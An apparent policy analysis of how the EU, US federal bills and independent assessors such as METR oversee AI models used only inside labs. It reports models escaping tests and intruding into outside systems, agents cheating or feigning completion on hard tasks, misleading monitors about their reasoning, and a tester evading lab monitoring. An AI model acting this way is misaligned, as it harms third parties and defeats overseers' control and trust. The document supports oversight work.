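If the company compares each version only with the one before, the model can gain almost 20 points in a quarter without any update counting as a material change. Comparing each version with the last one reported solves most of the problem. The Code's wording favours that comparison, since the company has to ask whether the safety argument it made for an earlier version still holds.

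This doesn't fully solve the problem, because changes come in different kinds. In a single month, a model might gain 3 points on the test, get access to one more database and start using twice as much computing power on each task. None of these changes may seem material, and there is no common scale for adding them up. Different teams may also approve them without anyone assessing them together. The company could reassess the model after a set number of changes of any kind, though engineers could then combine several changes into one.

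A trigger based on change responds faster to a sudden jump, as the second row of the table shows, and the company doesn't have to report when nothing has happened. But a company can't know that a score has risen unless it tests the model, so a rule based on test scores requires regular testing. New tools and extra computing power are easier to use as triggers, because engineers have to provide them and normally leave a record.

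Reports due on fixed dates, like California's, are better at catching slow changes, and officials can see when one is missing. Outsiders also know the date in advance, which would help anyone trying to organise a public discussion, whereas nobody outside the company can predict when a material change will occur. The two kinds of trigger work best together, as in the proposal by Charnock and colleagues.

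### The Commission's inquiries

In the first year that the duties for general-purpose models applied, the Commission's AI Office could only engage with companies informally. The European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that it could enforce the rules from 2 August 2026.

The Next Web reported in August that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than three months. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told the outlet that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation is now an offence in itself that the Commission can punish with a fine.

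The Commission's first test concerns two cases from the summer. One is OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model reached the internet during testing and got into three organisations' systems without authorisation. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials said on 31 July they were in talks with both companies. The companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information.

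On 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, mentioned requests to developers of the most advanced models. She said the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). On 14 October she said they also covered outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. She didn't name any company, but Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic the same day.

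On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), published on 6 December, is the newest account. The investigations could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any EU-based organisations.

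People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Lawyers have questioned this because both incidents happened during testing, which Article 2(8) exempts. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) points out that it's unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. The companies can argue that the real-world rule covers only tests planned to run outside the laboratory, and that they planned none. The Commission can answer that a test on other people's computers is a real-world test, even if nobody planned it that way. The Commission's argument seems harder to win here than the one about everyday staff use, since OpenAI's main model was a research prototype that nobody was yet using for work.

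The Commission may have an easier route if any of the models involved was already on the market in Europe. Article 2(8), which exempts testing done before a model reaches the market, wouldn't obviously cover tests of that model, and the duty to assess risks throughout the model's life would apply. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part in the Hugging Face intrusion, might be such a model. OpenAI could still object that the intrusion happened in July, before the Commission had the power to fine it.

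If the Commission loses the argument about testing, it could still claim authority over models that staff use for ordinary work, because the Act still covers those under Pistillo's reading of Article 2(8). If the Commission wins, developers would have to account for a model's risks before their staff rely on it. Some lawmakers and legal experts have asked whether the Act needs changing to cover technology still in testing.

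### Notice to the Commission and notice to the public

Almost everything that developers have to disclose about internal use under these rules goes to the Commission.

| Step | Who receives the information | Whether the public can comment |
|---|---|---|
| Notification that a model meets or will meet the 10^25 threshold | The Commission | No |
| Model report and its updates | The AI Office | No |
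| Serious incident report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office, on request | No |
| Summary of the content used for training | The public | No procedure for comments before the model is used |
| Consultation on the Commission's guidelines, 22 April to 22 May 2025 | Anyone who wished to respond | Yes |

The training summary is public, but it describes the material a company used to train a model and doesn't show who in the company is using the model or for what. The public learned of the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic from a speech and a news report, after the incidents and the companies' first answers.

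The 2025 consultation, by contrast, had published dates, and the Commission invited civil society and academics as well as companies to comment on how it should interpret the Act's main terms. A group that cared about internal deployment could have argued for a broad meaning of "placing on the market", though one month would have been very little time for a new citizens' panel.

For individual models, notification is the earliest step. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of it becoming known that the model will reach it. Companies plan large training runs in advance. If a company decided on 1 March to carry out a run that would end in June, it would have to notify the Commission by 15 March, about three months before its staff could use the finished model. None of the American reports would arrive that early. However, the company might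 not notify the Commission about a model it meant to keep in-house, because the Commission's FAQ in one place ties the duty to models that a company will place on the EU market.

The Commission could give outsiders the same three months by publishing the date of each notification and the company's name. But the threshold is a tenth of the one in California's law, so the list would include many models that hardly anyone would want to debate. It also wouldn't show when a company planned to give a model to its staff.

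## United States federal review before release, and models that may never be released

The United States government also sees some models early, but its main arrangement times that access by the planned release date. President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order directed federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to "other trusted partners". That period cannot be set for a model the company never plans to release.

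### What the order covers

The order is mainly about computer security. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of models' hacking ability to decide which are "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model "under development" qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the partners who will get it next. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing models.

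The 30-day window ends when partners get access, so it can open well before a public launch. Suppose the framework had existed in early 2026 and Anthropic's first partners had received Mythos Preview on 17 March, three weeks before the public announcement. A full window would have opened on 15 February, nine days before staff got the model, though there may not have been a usable version by then. The window covers the start of staff use only if partners get the model within 30 days after staff do. If a company kept a model internal for six months before giving it to partners, staff would already have been using it for five months when the window opened.

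The order does not mention internal use. The phrase "under development" comes closest, since it lets a developer bring a model to the government at any stage. But the developer must initiate this, and it leads only to early access before a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the framework as one for "pre-release access".

The finished framework might go further than the order. The administration reportedly completed it in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October analysis for Lawfare, Conner (2026) wrote that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. The order also does not require anyone to announce that a window has opened, so officials could be testing a model for a month without the public knowing that it exists.

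### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic restored both models on 1 July.

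OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 during those 19 days. It had planned to release the model to everyone on 26 June, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events made the framework voluntary in name only. The center is a critic of the administration, but the argument is persuasive because OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products and so had a strong reason to agree when the government asked. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing regime, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after release.

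If this review is a form of licensing, it covers only releases. The request to OpenAI concerned who outside the company could have GPT-5.6, and employees were free to use it while the public waited. In theory, export controls might apply to some internal use, because American rules can treat the transfer of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. A company might then need permission before its foreign engineers could work on its own model. But it is uncertain whether typing requests to a model counts as receiving technology, and such a rule would not restrict American staff.

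In both episodes, outsiders knew that a federal decision about a particular model was pending. Between 12 June and 1 July, anyone could have argued about the conditions for bringing Anthropic's models back. But the government kept its standards secret, and neither wait was long enough to convene a citizens' panel.

### Federal deadlines without a release

A newer federal arrangement uses calendar dates. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The White House presented it alongside a second executive order. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

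On 3 December the government's AI task force and the companies agreed deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January. The accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), so a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty.

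These dates apply even to a company that releases nothing, and outsiders know them in advance. An auditor could examine a model like Anthropic's Model 2 if the contract covers internal models. The dates don't show when a company will give its staff a new model. But in early December the companies still had several weeks to settle what their auditors would be allowed to see, and anyone who wanted the audits to cover internal use could still say so.

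### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Congress could make voluntary access mandatory. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy for AI systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over material such as a system's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a system without complying.

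The programme would test for loss of control and for "scheming behavior", both of which can arise in-house. But the bill defines "deploy" as releasing, selling or otherwise providing access to a system "outside the custody of the developer". Employees using a model on the company's own computers don't take it out of the company's custody. A company could refuse to join the programme, give the model to its entire staff and let it rewrite the code that trains its successor without breaking the ban on deployment.

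The bill's fine of at least $1 million a day also applies to developers that fail to take part or refuse a request, so Kwon and Casper go slightly too far in concluding that the bill has no way to enforce its rules on purely internal systems. If the Secretary of Energy asked for a model's weights and the company refused for 30 days, it would owe at least $30 million, even if it had never released the model. The company might reply that the bill covers only developers of systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce". Kwon and Casper think internal research would arguably qualify, but a court might have to decide.

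Detecting which developers are covered is a harder problem. Kwon and Casper point out that the Secretary can request material only from a developer known to have a large enough system. To know that, the Secretary needs to know how much computing power the developer used, which is the kind of information the request is supposed to obtain. The bill does not create a register of developers or require them to report new systems. A company could stay outside the programme for years, and officials might find out only if an employee told them or the company eventually released the model.

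This circular problem seems manageable for the best-known developers. The Secretary already knows that Anthropic and OpenAI train very large models, and could send each a standing request for information about every system above the threshold, released or not. A company that lied or stayed silent would then risk the daily fine. The problem is more serious for a developer that nobody suspects, such as a company in another industry that trains a large model for its own use.

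### Newer bills

The Risk Evaluation Act has not advanced since it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. Several newer bills deal with internal use more directly.

| Bill | Before a release | For a model that stays internal | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | The developer must be taking part in federal testing | Same duty to take part, but the deployment ban doesn't apply | In a Senate committee since September 2025 |
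| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | The developer publishes a transparency report | Quarterly summaries, outside assessment and possible emergency suspension | In House committees since July; a revised version followed |
| MONITOR Act | The developer needs federal approval | The approval requirement doesn't apply | New in December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test the model | Government evaluators test it before internal deployment | Discussion draft |

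Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) on 23 July, according to LegiScan's page on the bill. Its provisions on deployment and on quarterly summaries of internal use closely follow the laws in California and New York. It would also require large developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model, which would help officials know whom to ask. The very largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their internal use as well as their releases, with a report at least every six months.

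According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the July text would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a company's internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither state has this power. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a fresh finding. Congress would receive each order, and the company could challenge it in court. This would give officials a way to act on an alarming quarterly summary, though they would first have to recognise the danger from what the company had told them.

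The Hugging Face intrusion added to the pressure for such rules. In August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted the bill to cover model containment. By December, Representative Lori Trahan had produced a revised version of the bill, but Obernolte had not formally supported it.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the current proposals. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. The evaluators would have to know about a new model before staff could use it widely, so the bill would create a federal decision point at the stage that matters most for internal use, though the public would learn of the decision only if someone announced it.

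The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three December proposals with sponsors from both parties. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately after it became law, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the bill became law in March 2027, routine testing before internal deployment would begin in September 2028. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse.

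Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would turn the administration's informal control of releases into a licensing system. That would make decisions less arbitrary, but a licence that applies only to releases would also give companies a reason to keep models in-house. Most developers need revenue from customers, so few would withhold a model just to avoid paperwork. The incentive would be much stronger if the model might fail the test and already saves the company a lot of research time.

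### Whether to release the strongest models at all

Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI now doubt that their companies can safely release their most powerful models. Mills reported in Axios on 24 November that people inside and outside the two companies were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and whether to train new models at all. Some insiders think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want training to stop.

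How much it would help to restrict a model to internal use depends on the danger. It would help a lot against criminals who want a model to break into computers for them, since they could no longer simply open an account. But Mills's sources also describe models that cheat to earn rewards in training and give monitors misleading accounts of their reasoning. One researcher expected models smarter than people to be able to trick them. Restricting such a model to internal use would still leave it with the people who give it the widest permissions. Stopping training would prevent a still stronger successor, but the company could keep using the models it already has.

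An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. That answer doesn't address internal-only use, although OpenAI's review before staff use partly does. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility begins in training and extends to its own use of models, and that it may slow down or hold back even at a cost. As an example, Anthropic said it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to allow more time for security.

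Anthropic's position fits its experience with early versions of Mythos Preview and also exposes a weakness in the federal framework. Suppose a company opens a model to its staff on 1 March and plans to give it to partners on 1 September. The government could get access from 2 August. In July, the company decides that the model is too dangerous to release and cancels the plan, but its staff continue to use it. The 30-day window then never opens, so the framework gives the government no occasion to examine a model that the company itself considers dangerous.

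The same decision would also keep the model outside the scope of the Risk Evaluation Act's deployment ban and the MONITOR Act's approval requirement. The state laws would still require summaries of the risks from internal use. Federal officials could still ask to see the model, but only if they knew it existed. After the events of June, a company might well agree.

Mills reports that some people see a middle course, in which companies keep frontier models internal and offer outsiders products built on them for business, science or mathematics. This would further blur the definition of deployment. A drug company that can send requests to a model probably has access to it. If the developer instead runs the model itself and sells the drug company a list of promising molecules, the model stays in the developer's custody even though a customer receives its output.

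### Withholding as a decision the public can debate

Withholding a dangerous model can prevent a great deal of misuse, and it is easier to reverse than a release. A company can release a withheld model later, but it can't undo what people have already done with a released model or retrieve weights they have downloaded. Getting a dangerous model reviewed is therefore not a good reason to release it.

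A decision to withhold a model is a promising subject for public deliberation because the question of release stays open for as long as the company holds the model back. A panel could deliberate for several months and still influence the outcome. It could ask what evidence would justify a release, who should benefit from the model in the meantime, and whether employees should keep using a model that is too dangerous for everyone else. Anthropic has already disclosed decisions to withhold Mythos Preview and Model 2.

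However, companies make these announcements voluntarily, and an announcement about release can omit internal use. The federal framework could require notice whenever a developer cancels or indefinitely postpones the release of a covered model but continues to use it. This notice would replace the trigger lost when the release date was dropped. It would not cover a model that the company never intended to release, which would need a trigger based on staff use.

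### What published results reveal

The public can sometimes infer an unreleased model's existence from the work it has done. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased "research" version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproven for more than 150 years. Mills also mentions an unreleased OpenAI model that helped produce hundreds of mathematical proofs.

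The Riemann proof is strong evidence that, by November at the latest, Anthropic was running a model that customers couldn't use and that could contribute to mathematics of the highest difficulty. Readers can study the proof itself, so they don't have to rely on the company's description of the model's ability. Such a result may be more informative than a private test score about whether internal models are ahead of public ones.

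But outsiders can't tell from a proof when staff first got the model. Suppose employees started using it in August, found the proof in September and spent the next two months checking it and writing it up. Outsiders would see only the November date, which would also fit a model that had finished training in October, so they couldn't tell whether the disclosure lag was three months or a few weeks.

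Outsiders also can't tell from the result what else the model was doing. It might have been working on mathematics in a sealed environment with one researcher, or it might also have been writing much of the company's code with permission to start training runs. These situations carry very different risks. A finished proof doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much computing power the company used, or whether the model behaved badly along the way.

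Companies also choose which results to publish. Proving a famous theorem brings prestige without helping competitors, whereas a cheaper way to train the next model is worth keeping secret. Published results will therefore tend to reveal the internal uses least relevant to the public's concerns about AI research.

Even so, a published proof could help an official with the power to request materials, because it shows which company has an unreleased model worth asking about. If the developer had used the same model during those months only to improve its training code, the official would not have had that clue.

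## METR's assessments: inspecting internal models by calendar period

An assessor with access to a company's unreleased models can inspect them directly instead of guessing at their abilities from a published proof. In early 2026 METR got such access at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, on a schedule independent of their release plans. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published on 19 May 2026, covers the risks from agents working inside the four companies between 16 February and 16 March.

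METR assessed whole companies because testing a single model misses much of the danger. The damage a model could do inside a company also depends on the permissions staff give it and how well the company monitors it, and both can change while the model stays the same. So each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their unedited written reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about how staff used AI, how the company monitored it and how fast its models were improving.

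METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on what it could disclose, and then wrote the public report. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically.

### What METR found

METR looked for the conditions that would allow a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one. But according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) explains that "small" means roughly enough computing power to run one copy of a frontier model.

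The agents' abilities were very uneven. Where progress was easy to check, they completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy and stealth. For his attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring, METR's David Rein assembled 32 strategies, half of which were effective. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at identifying the effective ones. 80,000 Hours reports that Claude Opus 4.7, given four days and $5,000 to make as much money as it could, made nothing in any of four attempts.

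Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish hard tasks, or to look as if they had finished them. On one programming task that METR had made difficult, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts. Companies report much lower rates, because cheating becomes this common only on very difficult or impossible tasks. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. A model that started a rogue deployment in early 2026 would probably have done so to get more computing power for its task.

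As for opportunity, the companies' monitoring caught many instances of bad behaviour but varied in quality. Rein, playing a misbehaving model, got past Anthropic's monitors with modest effort. They would have caught him almost immediately if they had had access to his notes, which matters because the models of early 2026 had to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. He estimated that Anthropic would catch a deeply misaligned model within days, or weeks at most. This exercise is the Frontier Risk Report's best evidence of how well monitoring works under attack, but it covers only one company. For the other three, METR relied more on what the companies told it.

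METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months. Less than eight weeks after METR published this forecast, OpenAI's research models broke into Hugging Face. The intrusion grew out of a test that staff had set up, so it doesn't fully fit METR's definition, but it suggests the warning was reasonable.

### Whether METR saw Mythos Preview

Anthropic opened Claude Mythos Preview to its staff on 24 February, eight days into METR's window. From then on it was almost certainly the company's most capable internal model, so under a literal reading of the terms, METR should have had access to it. However, Anthropic may have chosen which models to share at the start of the window, when Opus 4.6 was still its best. The public record doesn't show whether METR tested Mythos Preview. 80,000 Hours points out that METR doesn't say, and METR's executive summary names none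 of the models that the four companies shared.

If METR tested Mythos Preview, independent scrutiny of the model could have begun up to a month before the leak that revealed its existence. If METR tested only Opus 4.6, its assessment missed the most important known internal deployment of those weeks, even though that deployment began inside the assessment window. A requirement to name the models tested, even after a delay, would let readers know which happened.

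### The terms the companies got

Participation was voluntary, and METR is open about the concessions it made. A company could withdraw without this being disclosed, provided it had not yet approved the use of any of its non-public information. Companies could also redact or anonymise any information about them that was not already public. METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, so some supporting details were removed without notice.

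METR, which needs good working relationships with the companies, also restrained itself. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies, and in some cases left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. A reader commenting on METR's summary thought the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

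That seems right, but METR had good reasons to accept the terms. It had no legal power to enter any of these companies, and a lawyer asked to approve an exercise with no template would probably have wanted a way out. The companies also gave something up, since they had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before the planned publication date, whereas earlier agreements had required METR to submit some of its reports for approval. The main finding was unwelcome to all four companies, which is some evidence that the exercise still had substance despite METR's concessions.

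Repeating the assessment would make it harder for a company to withdraw unnoticed. Readers of the first report cannot tell whether a fifth company joined in February and then left. But if a second report covered only three of the original four, readers would notice and ask why.

A company's formal rights over a review are a poor guide to how much it will remove. In October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's August risk report under terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). That review was fairly light and used only the company's internal version of the risk report. Two weeks later, METR published work based on much deeper access, and Anthropic removed a great deal from it.

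### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). To find out how much AI was accelerating the company's own AI research, they conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. METR's resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November.

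METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based on an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The score of Anthropic's models has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When every developer's models are included, the figure is 1.4. METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were nearer 1.3 or 3.

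It also guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, a judgement METR calls substantially uncertain. If that is right, the pace would have risen from 1 to about 1.2 without AI, and AI accounts for the rest of the rise to 1.9.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone with only the public models could have explained the data as a single jump when Mythos arrived, with no lasting change of pace. He says the internal models make that explanation hard to sustain, and that they raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. He also says METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations shaped the finding.

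Readers can check only part of the argument, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow further progress. Anthropic left METR free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk. The company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research would make the danger worse. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

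Still, the redactions limit what anyone else can do with the assessment. In September, six weeks before it appeared, *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that assessors should publish the evidence behind their verdicts wherever possible. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped lead the Frontier Risk Report, reasons that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to certify a company as safe, so outside scientists need to read the evidence and reach their own view. Publication also lets them judge whether the assessors are competent or too friendly to the company. The November assessment falls well short of that standard. A citizens' panel that received it would have had little evidence for deciding whether to accept METR's word.

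Mowshowitz supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full version. That would show the evidence to people with the authority to act on it, but the public would still have to rely on someone else's account of it.

### A disputed "not yet"

On 5 November, METR published a second document, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

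In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just under 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

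The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in any of these figures. But a threshold is either crossed or not, and readers of "not yet" would have concluded that the company had not crossed it. They could not have known how close it was until an outsider compared the two versions.

### The threshold and the securities filing

The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the policy's two conditions. Anthropic must observe, or expect, progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

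In the first week of November, Anthropic stated in its S-1 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. An S-1 is the document a company files with the American securities regulator before selling shares to the public. On 6 November, Cotra, who hadn't worked on METR's assessment, concluded from the assessment that Anthropic had already met the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended S-1 that it had. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

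If METR is right that the July models may have been past the threshold, the public learned of it up to 118 days late. Still, the two filings were unusual because they publicly warned that a threshold was near and then announced that the company had met it. Neither the company's risk reports nor the confidential quarterly summaries that California requires had given the public such a warning.

Duties to investors explain part of this. A company that leaves an important fact out of an S-1 can face lawsuits from people who bought its shares, so it has a strong reason to correct the document before the sale rather than wait for its next risk report. The obligation also comes from outside the company, unlike a deadline in a voluntary policy.

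But the sale of shares determined when Anthropic disclosed the news. If it had stayed private, it would have had no S-1 to amend and might have kept the news for a later risk report. A listed company reports to investors every quarter, and American rules give it four business days to announce certain events between those reports. These events include serious cybersecurity incidents, so the theft of a model's weights might qualify, but they do not include giving staff a new model. Google and Meta have been listed for years, and their shareholders receive no notice when employees start using a new model.

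Investors and the public also care about different things. Shareholders welcome faster research unless it leads to costs or lawsuits, so a company could satisfy them while saying little about dangers to other people. Quarterly filings are a useful supplement because they come at predictable times and a panel could read them for hints about internal use, but a company has no duty to explain in them what a new model is doing inside its systems.

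### Embedded assessors and what they may publish

METR's work at Anthropic was an early embedded assessment. On 15 October, nine weeks after METR's staff arrived, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Evaluators would instead see that material and share reasoned conclusions.

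OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised similar access in September. The programme OpenAI announced on 16 November is more limited, and its four assessors work under different terms.

Apollo Research has the assignment closest to internal deployment. Its six staff will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, including while employees are using them, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It will publish two reports, one of them on internal deployment. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but can't demand this merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo may say so.

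Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. The laboratory's staff will have access to at least one model that exists only inside the company, but the agreement forbids them to publish results about such models. The unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

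This rule makes public reporting depend on release again, because the public report can include only results from released models. Suppose Transluce finds in December that an internal model deceives the people who test it. If OpenAI never releases that model, the report can't contain the finding, even if thousands of employees use the model every day. The committee will know and can press the company to act.

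Goodfire, an interpretability company, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise.

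Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees can point out what an assessor has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

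The reply is fair for a first attempt, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. Transluce will publish which access it requested, which requests OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected its conclusions. That term is worth copying in the meantime, because readers who can't see the evidence can at least learn what access the company refused.

### How old the findings were

| METR's work | State of affairs it describes | Published | Age of the findings |
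|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report | 16 February to 16 March | 19 May | 64 to 92 days |
| Review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report | Models as of 15 July | 20 October | 97 days |
| Review of the section on automated research | Models as of 15 July | 5 November | 113 days |
| Assessment of AI acceleration at Anthropic | 12 August to 29 October | 5 November | 7 to 85 days |

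By 19 May, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for 84 days. The Frontier Risk Report therefore came much too late for anyone who wanted a say in the decision to deploy it internally. Several other matters were still open at all four companies, including the permissions staff give to agents and the quality of monitoring.

Much of the delay came from the way the companies released information. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes how METR had to show that every question was obviously connected to risk, which made it hard to discover things nobody had thought to ask about. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months, only a small group within METR could see and discuss all the material. When METR could talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations that were new to the team.

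The November assessment came out only a week after METR's stay ended, which shows that publication can be much faster, but it omitted most of the best evidence. With only one fast and one slower publication to compare, it's hard to say whether publishing faster makes an assessment less open, or whether Anthropic had more to keep secret in an inquiry about the methods behind its progress.

### Whether a panel could plan around a calendar

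METR tentatively planned to repeat the Frontier Risk Report in late 2026, but there is no sign that it has done so. On 5 December, its front page featured the Anthropic assessment and METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, but no second Frontier Risk Report. This is weak evidence, because the page didn't feature the first report either, and METR may have begun collecting information without announcing it. If a new window closed on 15 December and publication again took 64 days, the results would appear on 17 February 2027.

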